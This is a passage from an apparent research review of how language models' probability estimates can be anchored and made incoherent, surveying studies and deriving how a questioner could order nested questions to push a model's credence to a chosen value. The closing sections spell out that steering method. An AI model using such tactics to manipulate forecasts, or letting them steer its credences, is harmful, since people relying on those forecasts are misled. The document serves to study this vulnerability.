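With the random numbers, the small model Qwen3-8B had an average index of about 0.946, meaning its answers after the high number were a little more than twice its answers after the low one, even though the prompt described the numbers as random. For gpt-oss-120b the index was 0.039, a difference of about 3%. Jhang describes the averages for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as small, and the pull on Claude was not statistically reliable.

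These results are less reassuring than they look. Huang and colleagues chose their questions because models at the time could not answer them. In a preliminary check, GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash answered too many correctly, so Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for them. A model that has since learned how many fjords there are can answer without relying on an anchor, so its low index is little evidence of how an anchor would affect its forecasts.

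The comparison between random and reliable sources has a similar problem. The "reliable" number was always wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a model may have been right to ignore it. Jhang points out that the comparison measures how far models respond to the description of a source, not how accurate they are.

Jhang also tried asking for five weighted estimates instead of one. This cut the index for random numbers from 0.946 to 0.338 in Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.039 to 0.197 in gpt-oss-120b. So changing the answer format can make a model either more or less open to anchoring.

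Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, describe an earlier finding by Owusu and Feldman that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. Confidence here means how strongly the model prefers one answer to the others, which is separate from the credence itself. For example, a model could be very sure that the right probability for a coin toss is 50%. If the finding carries over to forecasts, the credences easiest to steer will be those where the model would have given quite different numbers in repeated fresh conversations.

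### Whether stronger models anchor less

Several studies, including one by Huang and colleagues, suggest that a number in the conversation pulls a language model's numerical answers towards it. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulated price negotiations in which the seller opened with an anchor, and found that reasoning models were less susceptible to it. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports a pricing test with 20 runs per condition, in which the anchoring index was 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5. The other models tested gave the same price every time, whatever the anchor.

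Other studies had different results. Jhang cites work by Lou and Sun in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when they reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the number. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found no steady trend with model size in a judgement task. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note giving the attempt number and a score from an earlier evaluation. That score was a random number below the pass mark of 4. The study attempted 192,000 gradings.

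The note lowered the average grade in seven of the eight models. The largest fall was 0.71 points, in Claude 4.5 Sonnet, followed by 0.41 in GPT-4.1. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B shifted by only 0.01 points, less than both the 3-billion-parameter Llama model (0.25) and the 70-billion-parameter one (0.03).

Some of this fall may be a reasonable response to the note, because the models could not know that the earlier score was random. A low score from a previous evaluator is some evidence that a text is poor, though weaker evidence if the text has since been revised, as the note said it had. Part of the fall also came from the word "revision" and the attempt number, so the effect of the score alone was smaller than these figures.

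The studies disagree partly because they gave the models different tasks. Strong models resist an anchor on questions of fact because they can often recall the answer. They have no grade to recall for a new piece of creative writing, and Kapetanovic and colleagues found a much larger effect there than for code review. Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though, because the effect was also large when the model had to grade answers to factual questions instead of giving them. Forecasting is probably more like grading than recall, so the studies of factual quantities may understate how easily current models can be steered.

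Kapetanovic and colleagues also found that the pull may not be proportional to the anchor. In GPT-4.1, and to some extent in Llama-3.2-3B, adding the note changed the grades a lot, but whether the earlier score was, say, 1 or 3 mattered much less. The anchoring index cannot show this because it is calculated from only two anchors. If forecasts behave the same way, a questioner could use a number to push a credence up or down but would struggle to fine-tune it by changing the number slightly.

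Telling the model to take care doesn't reliably help. Where Kapetanovic and colleagues tested them, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the note reduced the note's total effect on grades. Huang and colleagues gave two small models useful background facts before the question, which raised the share of anchored questions from 35% to 51% in Llama-3.1-8B. Prompting the model to set out its own standard before answering lowered Llama's share to 25% but didn't lower Qwen2.5-7B's.

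### Where the anchor acts inside the network

Owusu and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that carry the effect. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct answer and both anchors. For one question, the correct answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. They preceded each question with a sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on one of the anchors. In a matching control prompt, they replaced the number with a row of Xs.

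The tests covered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each before and after instruction tuning. In the tuned Qwen model, the low anchor moved the average answer down by 14% of the range of the options, and the high anchor moved it up by 20%. Together, these shifts are roughly equivalent to an anchoring index of 0.34. In the tuned Llama model, the corresponding shifts were only 6% and 2%.

To trace the effect, they measured how much higher the model scored the correct option than the anchor's option, then estimated how much each connection between the network's components contributed to the change in this gap when a number replaced the Xs. As a check, they ran the control prompt but kept its activity only in the highest-ranked connections, and used activity from the anchor prompt everywhere else. If those connections carry the effect, the model should behave almost as though it had never seen the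 number.

A small set of connections within the network accounted for most of the anchor's effect. On a scale where 1 means that a small part of the network accounts for the whole effect, connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, while a comparable method that ranked whole components scored 0.60 to 0.71. So the anchor seems to act through particular connections between components, and the components seem to have other functions too. About two thirds of the top connections for low anchors were also among the top connections for high anchors, so the same mechanism seems to pull answers both up and down.

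Where the anchoring effect arises differs between models. Huang and colleagues traced it to the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B and described anchoring as shallow. Owusu and colleagues also found it relatively early in Llama, but in the middle and later layers in Qwen. Instruction tuning left the general location unchanged but altered which individual connections mattered most, so a repair designed for one version of a model might not work on the next. All of this evidence comes from small models choosing a letter from a list, and nobody has shown that the same pathways are involved when a large model writes "35%".

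### Who put the number there

The user can introduce an anchor by stating a number or including one in a question, or the model can produce one itself. Most of the evidence above is about numbers from the user. If a user says that a reliable source puts the chance at 70%, the model may move towards 70% just because it treats the claim as evidence.

Someone asked "Is it above 70%?" could reasonably infer that 70% is not absurd, even though the question makes no claim, because people usually ask about thresholds they consider plausible. Tversky and Kahneman ruled out this inference by picking the number with the wheel, and Jhang by using the random-number generator. Huang and colleagues did not say in their two-step questions where the number came from, so their index may include some reasonable inference as well as bias.

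The two-step procedure also makes the model commit to an answer ("higher" or "lower") before it gives an estimate. Armstrong's experiments showed that a bare "yes" can change the next answer, so this commitment might cause part of the effect. But when Huang and colleagues traced the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, the number and the words "higher" and "lower" in the question had a clear influence, while the model's own reply had hardly any. They traced it on only ten questions, six of which used the two-step procedure.

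A questioner who avoids putting numbers in questions has to rely on the model's own earlier answers. There is very little direct evidence on how strongly these answers pull a later probability. The closest is *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026), which compared three models' stated confidence in an answer before and after four neutral follow-up requests, such as a request to elaborate, using 15 questions per model. Confidence fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, rose by 0.7 in GPT-5.2 and hardly changed in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all of Claude's fall came from open-ended questions, where its confidence dropped from about 87% to 78%.

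Even these small shifts may be unreliable. As a control, Harshavardhan asked the same questions repeatedly, each time in a new conversation. Gemini's calibration error, which is the gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right, fell from 0.327 to 0.005 between the first repetition and the second. Nothing carries over between conversations, so repetition can't have improved the model, and the fall suggests a problem with the measurement. The experiment also tested the model's confidence in a single answer as it elaborated on that answer, whereas steering would require a credence about one event to affect a credence about another.

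Models treat their own words differently from a user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, 2026) reports that models' confidence ratings were up to 26% better calibrated when their answers were presented as the user's. An "80%" from the model may therefore have more influence than an "80%" from the user, although the experiment did not test this.

Models also differ in how firmly they hold to an earlier verdict. *DERELAB* (2026) uses logic puzzles in which new information changes the right answer. GPT-5.1 kept its original answer in 43% of cases involving rules with exceptions, but in only 5% of those involving properties passed down through categories. GPT-5-mini kept its original answer in about 2% of cases. These figures are at most weak evidence about probability estimates, because a model that keeps its verdict may still revise a probability.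 In the legal cases, GPT-4o's early rating seemed to push its final rating in the opposite direction.

An anchor might also affect only the thing it was about. In *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021), people compared thirteen objects with a random number each, all on the same scale, before they estimated anything. Each number still influenced the later estimate of its object, despite the other numbers people had considered in the meantime. If models are similar, early numbers in a long series of questions could keep their effect, but a number in a question about 2100 might affect later answers about 2100 more than answers about 2040.

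A researcher could test this directly by writing either "60%" or "90%" into the conversation as the model's own answer about a Mars landing by 2100, then asking about 2040. An answer of 25% for 2040 is consistent with both numbers, so any difference between the two sets of answers would come from the model's response to its apparent earlier credence. That difference could be anchoring, but it could also be a reasonable inference. A model that takes 90% to be its own considered view of 2100 has some reason to be more optimistic about 2040 as well, because the two events depend on the same rockets and budgets. To separate the two explanations, the researcher could put the same numbers into an answer about something unrelated, such as the chance of rain in Lisbon, and see how much of the difference remained.

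## Do models respect the logic of nested events?

A landing on Mars by 2032 is also a landing by 2040, so a model that gives the 2032 date a higher probability has made a mistake, whatever the true chances are. Researchers can therefore test a model's coherence on questions about the future without waiting for the outcomes. Models often fail such tests when researchers ask each question in a new conversation, and fail much less often when they ask the questions in the same conversation.

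### Errors that people make

In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman told people about Linda, a woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people answered by judging how well each option fit the description of Linda, who sounds more like a feminist than like a bank teller.

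People can also give one event two different probabilities, depending on how the question describes it. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) recounts an experiment by Rottenstreich and Tversky in which people thought death by murder more likely when the question split it into murder by a stranger and murder by an acquaintance. Judging an event more likely when its parts are listed than when it is described as a whole is called the unpacking effect. Support theory (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains the effect by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. A list of parts reminds them of possibilities they would otherwise overlook.

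Something similar happens when people judge the parts in separate questions. Their probabilities typically add up to more than the probability of the whole, and the excess grows as the parts get finer, according to *Decision Principles to justify Carnap's Updating Method* (2013). But for just two parts, an event and its opposite, the sum is about 100% on average. Costello and Watts, in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), showed that random noise in people's memories could explain both findings. In their model, noise pulls the average estimate towards 50%:

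$$\text{average estimate} = (1 - 2d)\,p + d$$

Here $p$ is the estimate without noise and $d$ is the amount of noise. If $d$ is 0.1, two opposite events at 30% and 70% become 34% and 66%, which still add up to 100%. Three events at 33.3% each become 36.7% and add up to 110%.

This pull brings the estimates for nested events closer together but can't reverse their order on average, because a higher $p$ always gives a higher estimate. It only makes random variation more likely to reverse them in a single pair of answers. If a model still rates the narrower event higher on average over many samples, this kind of noise isn't the reason.

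### One question per conversation

Early results for language models looked much like those for people. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They asked about each event and each combination separately, then put the answers into sums that should come to zero, such as

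$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

If every answer contains an extra $d$, this sum comes to $d$ instead, because it adds two probabilities and subtracts only one. The models' answers fitted this pattern, with sums further from zero the more the added terms outnumbered the subtracted ones. Larger models were more coherent, but none was fully coherent. Zhu and Griffiths prefer a different explanation, in which a model combines limited evidence about an event with a starting assumption centred on 50%, but this leads to the same formula for average answers.

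In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) ran ten kinds of check on thousands of sets of forecasting questions, again asking each question separately. They counted an inconsistency as a failure only if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite when the questions came from prediction markets, and 52% when they came from news articles. For pairs in which one event implied the other, the failure rates were 27% and 18%. The lower rates make sense because the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to exactly 100%, while a narrower event can have any probability up to that of the wider one.

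More consistent models also tended to forecast better. The correlation between overall inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the measure and the set of questions. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to agree with its answers to related questions, the forecasts passed more consistency checks of the same kind but didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

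Newer models appear to commit the conjunction fallacy less often. Jhang cites a study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements violated the conjunction rule, compared with 58.5% of people's. However, success on the best-known examples is weak evidence that a model respects the rule, because it may have seen them in training.

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) show how misleading such examples can be. They tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs of the original conjunction problem and wrongly in all 500 runs of an adapted version, with an average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 new scenarios, it chose wrongly in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was always right in eleven scenarios and always wrong in nine,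 so the wording mattered far more than chance variation between runs.

### Describing an event by its parts

A recent test of language models found the opposite of the unpacking effect. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave Jev and the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B 160 short texts, each of which fit exactly one of three labels. For example, one sentence might support another, contradict it, or do neither. They asked separately whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was "either Y or Z". The last two questions describe the same event, once as a whole and once by its parts.

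| | If coherent | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B (token probabilities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum for the three labels | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Sum for a label and its negation | 1 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| "Y or Z" minus "not X" | 0 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Nested pairs reversed by more than 5 points | 0% | 8.4% | 14.5% |

Jev's first two sums resemble the human pattern in that the excess is larger for three parts than for two. On average, its probabilities were 4.7 percentage points too high for single labels and 4.3 points too low for "Y or Z", as a pull towards 50% would produce. That pull doesn't explain its answers to "not X", which were almost exactly right on average.

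Neither model showed the unpacking effect, since both gave "Y or Z" a lower probability than "not X". But the effect was unlikely to appear in this test, because every question began by defining all three labels, so naming Y and Z couldn't add a possibility that the question hadn't already mentioned. A question that splits a Mars landing into one by a government and one by a private company might well add one.

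Qwen's low sum of 0.71 is also weak evidence of its stated credences, because it comes from the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no". When Li and colleagues asked Qwen to write down its probabilities for the three labels, they added up to about 1.03. The researchers didn't collect written probabilities for "Y or Z", so the test doesn't show whether unpacking affects Qwen's stated credences.

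### Measuring incoherence as a guaranteed profit

Each of these checks tests one rule of probability, but a measure based on betting can test a whole set of answers at once. If a model will buy or sell a ticket on any event at the price its probability implies, someone can make a Dutch book against it (a set of bets that guarantees them a profit) whenever its probabilities are incoherent. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that nobody can do this if the probabilities are coherent.

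*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) uses the size of this guaranteed profit to measure incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar gave models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. The returns were in units of the stock's usual daily variation, so −1 meant an unusually bad day and 1 an unusually good one. Cutting the scale at −1, 0 and 1 gives four ranges, which combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one.

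In one example, a model gave these three probabilities:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 |

The first two events make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to only 0.7833. At the model's prices, a trader could buy a ticket that pays $100 on each of the two narrow ranges for $78.33 in total, and sell one that pays $100 on the wide range for $81.67. If the return lands between −1 and 1, the trader collects $100 on one of the narrow tickets and pays it out on the wide one. Otherwise no ticket pays, so the trader keeps $3.34 either way.

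Anyone could raise this profit by making bigger bets, so Andrews and Sarkar divide it by the total face value of the tickets. Here that gives 3.34/300, or about 0.0111. In general, the measure, called the arbitrage profit, is

$$\ell = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_{\text{outcomes}} \; \sum_i b_i\,(m_i - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The trader's stake on the event is $b_i$, which is negative for a sale. The trader chooses the stakes that give the largest profit in the worst case.

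The arbitrage profit also measures how far the model's probabilities are from being coherent. It is the smallest amount such that the model could make them coherent without changing any one of them by more than that amount. In the example, they become coherent if the probabilities of the two narrow ranges each rise by 1.11 percentage points and that of the wide range falls by 1.11.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of stock and date, asking every question in a new session. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average arbitrage profit, at 0.002067, and Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.1994, almost a hundred times as much. To be coherent, the first model would have had to move at least one of its probabilities by about 0.2 percentage points on average, and the second by about 20. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores (the average squared difference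 between the forecast and the outcome) ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models were generally also more accurate.

The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, was not among the most capable of those tested, which included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The task may have suited it, because a model can get coherent answers by counting how many of the 60 returns fall in each range. Including those counts in the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B more coherent. Forecasting a Mars landing or a war involves no similar counting, so these figures may be a poor guide to coherence on such questions.

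With the number of questions held constant, GPT-OSS-120B was also more incoherent on sets in which some of the events added up exactly to another. This is partly because more logical links between events create more ways for a model's answers to conflict.

Averaging over fresh conversations removes the contradictions in Goldstein's example, but it didn't solve the problem here. Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five answers per question from GPT-OSS-120B and found only a modest improvement, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. The model's fresh-context credences were themselves slightly incoherent.

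### A gut feeling of 70%

In another test, Andrews and Sarkar added a short personal note to each question for GPT-OSS-120B. The most harmful notes were a remark that "my gut says the probability is around 70%", which the person admitted was uninformed, and a statement that the person felt optimistic. Irrelevant details could increase the arbitrage profit tenfold. Even a note that the person had drunk coffee that morning, or that their phone battery was at 70%, made the answers significantly less coherent.

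Anchoring would explain the harm from the gut feeling. The same note accompanied all 14 questions, including those about an event and its opposite. If the number pulled both answers towards 70%, their sum would move towards 140%. But anchoring can't explain the effect of the coffee, and Andrews and Sarkar didn't test why any of the notes had an effect.

Some notes might be evidence, since someone who is optimistic about a stock may have a reason to be. A model could then reasonably raise its probability of a good day, but it should also lower its probability of a bad day to match. Whether or not an update is justified, coherence requires the model to adjust its probabilities for all related events.

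### Asking the questions together

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one message, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared, falling to about the level rounding would cause. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped, but pairing events that were neither nested nor opposite made the answers less coherent. So the improvement seems to depend on grouping events that constrain each other, not just on asking about more than one at a time.

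Jhang found a smaller difference in some of the newest models, using character sketches like the one of Linda. One sketch describes Tomasz, who hikes almost every weekend and keeps a list of the birds he has seen. The model estimated the probability that he drives a long-haul truck (unlikely), that he belongs to a birdwatching club (likely), that both are true, and that at least one is true. It gave the four estimates either in separate calls or in a single call.

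Jhang subtracted the probability of the unlikely statement from the probability of both statements together. For a coherent model, the result is never positive. Asking separately raised the average result by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jhang had decided in advance that a difference below 5 points would be too small to matter much. The models also did not generally commit the fallacy when asked separately. In Claude and in Gemini's high-reasoning setting, the combination was still less probable on average than the unlikely statement alone.

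In both experiments, the model saw all the questions before it answered any of them. A questioner who wants to steer a model would ask one at a time. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested that arrangement. They took forecasting questions about politics, economics and technology and built 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules:

- An event and its opposite must add up to 100%.
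- Two wordings of the same event must get the same probability.
- In a series of six nested events, a narrower event must never be more probable than a wider one.

They asked the questions once in separate conversations and once in a single conversation, where each new question followed the model's earlier answers. The model had to reply with a bare number. These are some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers from separate conversations:

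| Question | Answer | Related question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass when October 2026 ends? | 60% | 75% or more? | 80% |
| Will Nvidia's stock close below $150 on any day in 2026? | 80% | Below $140? | 90% |
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will it not? | 88% |
| Will an India–Pakistan conflict cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

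When Filbry and colleagues questioned three models in separate conversations, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions within one conversation, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 1 scenario out of 30 for Gemma-4-31B. It also fell markedly for Qwen-2.5-32B, an older model that doesn't reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that carries over from one conversation to the next.

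The sample is too small to estimate the rates precisely. If the scenarios were independent, three failures out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 27%. Still, the difference between more than half and a tenth is too large to dismiss as chance.

The test's strictness also inflates the first figure. Any deviation counted, so an event and its opposite failed if they added up to 101%, and one reversal among the 15 pairs in a nested series failed the whole series. Each answer was a single random sample, so averaging many samples, as the definition of fresh-context credence requires, might remove some of the contradictions between conversations. In a shared conversation, the model's earlier answers were in its context and it could fit the next number to them, which would hide both random variation and real disagreement.

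Filbry and colleagues also asked each nested series in only one order, usually from the widest event to the narrowest. They didn't check whether reversing the order would change the numbers, so their experiment measures coherence but not path-independence.

Asking questions together doesn't always make the answers coherent. When Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about a text in one request, its probabilities were just as incoherent as when they sent the questions separately. In the conjunction scenarios of Imperatrice and colleagues, Jev was given both statements together and still often chose the wrong one. Jev's design isn't public, but it may answer each question in a bundle without access to its other answers, whereas the language models in the shared conversations could see their earlier numbers.

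### Coherent conversations that contradict each other

If a model's fresh-context credences are incoherent, but it is coherent within every conversation, then the order of the questions must change its answers. Suppose the model rates a narrow event $N$ above a wider event $W$ when each is the first question in a new conversation. In a conversation that begins with $W$, coherence prevents the answer about $N$ from exceeding the answer the model has just given. Averaged over many conversations, this means

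$$c(N \mid W \text{ asked first}) \;\le\; c(W \mid \text{nothing before}) \;<\; c(N \mid \text{nothing before})$$

So the average credence in $N$ is lower when the question about $W$ comes first, by at least the size of the original contradiction. Asking about $N$ first instead raises the average credence in $W$ by at least as much. Neither shift depends on anchoring or on a wish to please the user. For a model as coherent as GPT-OSS-120B was on stock returns, this minimum shift is tiny, although other causes could still make its answers depend on the order. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Donbass, it would be 20 percentage points, if the two single answers are close to the averages.

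The Taiwan question illustrates the same point with an event and its opposite. Suppose Gemini repeats its first answers and then follows the rules of probability. A user who first asks whether China will blockade or quarantine Taiwan gets 35%, and then 65% that it won't. A user who first asks whether China will refrain gets 88%, which leaves 12% for a blockade or quarantine. The two users get probabilities 23 points apart for the same event, and neither would find a contradiction by checking their own conversation.

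## Can a sequence of nested questions bring a credence to a chosen value?

The two imagined users who asked Gemini about Taiwan got different probabilities by accident. Someone who knew which of the model's answers conflict could choose the order deliberately. Whether they could also choose the final number depends on how the model uses its earlier answers. It might treat them as fixed and make later answers consistent with them, or it might drift towards the last number it gave. Two hypothetical answerers, one for each possibility, show how much control a questioner could have over the final number. No study has shown that a language model follows either rule.

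### What earlier answers leave open

Suppose a model puts a Mars landing at 2% by 2032 and 80% by 2100. To find what it can then say about 2040 without contradicting itself, split the future into four outcomes. The first landing comes by 2032, from 2033 to 2040, from 2041 to 2100, or not by 2100. Call their probabilities $p_1$ to $p_4$. None can be negative, they add up to 1, and the two answers require

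$$p_1 = 0.02, \qquad p_1 + p_2 + p_3 = 0.80$$

The probability of a landing by 2040 is $p_1 + p_2$. It can range from 2%, when $p_2$ is zero, to 80%, when $p_3$ is zero. This is the coherent range for 2040, meaning the values that don't contradict the earlier answers. It is so wide that coherence barely restricts the model here.

De Finetti showed that coherent answers leave an interval of this kind whatever the events, and named the result the "Fundamental Theorem of Probability". *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates* (Mundici, 2021) gives a short proof. The main idea is that if one probability distribution fits the earlier answers and gives the new event 20%, and another fits them and gives it 50%, then any blend of the two also fits, and the blends cover every value in between. If the earlier answers contradict each other, no distribution fits them and the interval is empty.

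The ends of the range are the lowest and highest values of a sum whose terms must satisfy some linear conditions. Computers routinely find them by linear programming. Lad, Dickey and Rahman, in *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, recast the theorem in this form and extended it to people who give only upper and lower bounds, or only say which of two events is more likely.

*Convenient Interactive Computing for Coherent Imprecise Prevision Assessments*, by the statistician James Dickey, describes a program that uses the theorem to question experts. The program computes the range for the next quantity, the expert picks a value inside it, and the program recomputes the other ranges, which can only shrink. In Dickey's medical example, the expert's first answers put the chance that a patient with a positive skin test has tuberculosis between 0.05% and 0.20%. Once the expert adds that 7% of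 people test positive, the range narrows to 0.07% to 0.14%.

Dickey notes that the order of the answers makes no mathematical difference, because the same answers leave the same range in any order. But an expert who is asked the questions in a different order sees different ranges along the way and may answer differently. A questioner could exploit this to steer the expert.

The theorem does not determine which value someone will pick. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) notes that de Finetti gave no rule for choosing within the range. Predicting a model's answer therefore requires an extra assumption, and the two answerers make different ones.

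### An answerer that changes as little as possible

The first answerer starts from its fresh-context credence and moves only if its earlier answers force it to. If $q_k$ is its fresh-context credence in the event of question $k$, and the coherent range runs from $L_k$ to $U_k$, its answer is

$$x_k = \min\big(\max(q_k,\, L_k),\; U_k\big)$$

This is $q_k$ if that lies within the range, and otherwise the nearer end of the range.

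Suppose an answerer is asked about three invented events in a coastal city next year. The target event is that a flood drives at least 1,000 residents from their homes, and the answerer's fresh-context credence in it is 30%. The narrower event, described vividly, is that a hurricane breaks the sea wall and the resulting flood drives at least 1,000 residents from their homes. The answerer gives it 40%. The wider event, described blandly, is that some natural hazard drives at least 1,000 residents from their homes. The answerer gives it 20%.

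| Order of questions | Narrower event | Target event | Wider event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each in its own conversation | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Narrower, then target | 40% | 40% | |
| Wider, then target | | 20% | 20% |

To stay coherent, the answerer must give a flood at least 40% if it has already given the hurricane 40%, but at most 20% if it has instead given natural hazards 20%. Each conversation is coherent on its own, even though the two give a flood different credences.

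This works only because the three fresh-context credences contradict each other. If an answerer's fresh-context credences all fit one probability distribution, no order of questions can change its answers. The first answer is the fresh-context credence, because nothing precedes it. If all the answers so far are fresh-context credences, the next fresh-context credence is consistent with them, so it lies in the coherent range and the answerer gives it unchanged. By induction, every answer is the fresh-context credence.

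The reachable interval for an event runs from the lowest to the highest credence that a questioner can obtain by choosing the earlier questions. For this answerer, if the questions stick to a single chain of nested events, the interval for a target $T$ is

$$\Big[\,\min_{W \supseteq T} q(W),\;\; \max_{N \subseteq T} q(N)\Big]$$

where $W$ ranges over the target and the wider events in the chain, and $N$ over the target and the narrower ones. In the flood example it runs from 20% to 40%. A narrower event can only push the target up, and a wider one can only push it down.

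To get a particular value within the interval, such as 35%, the questioner needs a narrower event that the answerer puts at that value when asked about it first in a new conversation. They could look for one by trying different descriptions in separate conversations, since each extra detail defines a new, narrower event.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the same rules of probability apply to answers from separate conversations, because they are all estimates about the same world. Even if those answers were never meant to fit together, that wouldn't help a user whom someone else had led to 40%.

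How far a questioner could move a real model's credence depends on the model's worst contradictions, but most studies report typical ones. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) inferred probabilities for factual statements from the internal activity of 12 models. It also estimated, for pairs of statements, how likely each model considered one given the other. The median adjustment needed to make these numbers coherent was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject. In the label experiment by Li and colleagues, the narrower event's probability exceeded the wider one's by an average of only 1.3 percentage points in Jev and 3.3 in Qwen, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero. Neither study used stated credences about future events from a leading language model.

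A questioner can search for the rare large contradictions and ignore the rest, but some of those they find will be due to chance. If they ask about 200 narrower events once each and keep the highest answer, that answer will usually be higher than the model's average for the same event, and the effect will shrink when they repeat the question.

A questioner can also exploit random variation in a model's answers. The proof assumes that every answer equals the average, but a model's answers vary. Suppose its answers about the hurricane average 25% and range from 15% to 40%. A questioner can restart the conversation until the model says 40%, and only then ask about the flood. To avoid contradicting itself, the model must then give at least 40% for the flood, even though its average answers are coherent.

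### An answerer that drifts towards its last answer

The second answerer doesn't check for contradictions. It mixes its fresh-context credence with whatever number it gave last:

$$x_k = (1 - w)\,q_k + w\,x_{k-1}$$

The weight $w$ is the strength of the model's self-commitment, meaning how much its earlier answer influences its answer to a different question. At $w = 0$ the model ignores the earlier answer, and at $w = 1$ it repeats that answer. The first answer has nothing before it, so $x_1 = q_1$.

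Suppose a target has a fresh-context credence of 30% and $w$ is 0.4. One questioner starts with a narrow event and widens it, while another starts with a wide event and narrows it.

| | First event | Second event | Third event | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widening: fresh-context credence | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Widening: answer | 5% | 8% | 15% | 24% |
| Narrowing: fresh-context credence | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
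| Narrowing: answer | 90% | 78% | 61% | 42% |

The credence in the target ends up 18 points higher by one route than by the other. This time the fresh-context credences are coherent. Both conversations are coherent too, since the answers rise as the event widens and fall as it narrows. So a questioner could steer this answerer even if its credences were perfectly coherent across conversations.

The second answerer's credence also moves in the opposite direction from the first's. A wider event can never raise the first answerer's credence in the target, but it usually raises the second's, because wider events usually have higher probabilities.

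A long, gradual sequence shifts the answer less than a single question does here, because each extra question lets the answerer move back towards its own view. If the second questioner skips the two middle events and goes straight from 90% to the target, the answer is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 90%, or 54%.

Let $e_k = x_k - q_k$ be the lag, the amount by which an answer exceeds the fresh-context credence. If the fresh-context credence falls by the same amount $\delta$ at every step, then

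$$e_k = w\,(x_{k-1} - q_k) = w\,(e_{k-1} + \delta)$$

The lag stops growing when $e_k = e_{k-1}$. Solving $e = w(e + \delta)$ gives

$$e = \frac{w\,\delta}{1 - w}$$

With $w = 0.4$ and steps of 20 points, the lag levels off at about 13 points. Splitting the same journey into smaller steps makes $\delta$ smaller and the lag with it. These are the final answers when the questioner goes from 90% to 30% in equal steps:

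| Number of steps | Size of each step | Answer for the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 points | 54% |
| 2 | 30 points | 47% |
| 3 | 20 points | 42% |
| 6 | 10 points | 37% |
| 60 | 1 point | 31% |

The best tactic against this answerer is therefore to ask one question just before the target. To bring the target to a chosen value $x^*$, the previous answer must be

$$x_{k-1} = \frac{x^* - (1 - w)\,q_k}{w}$$

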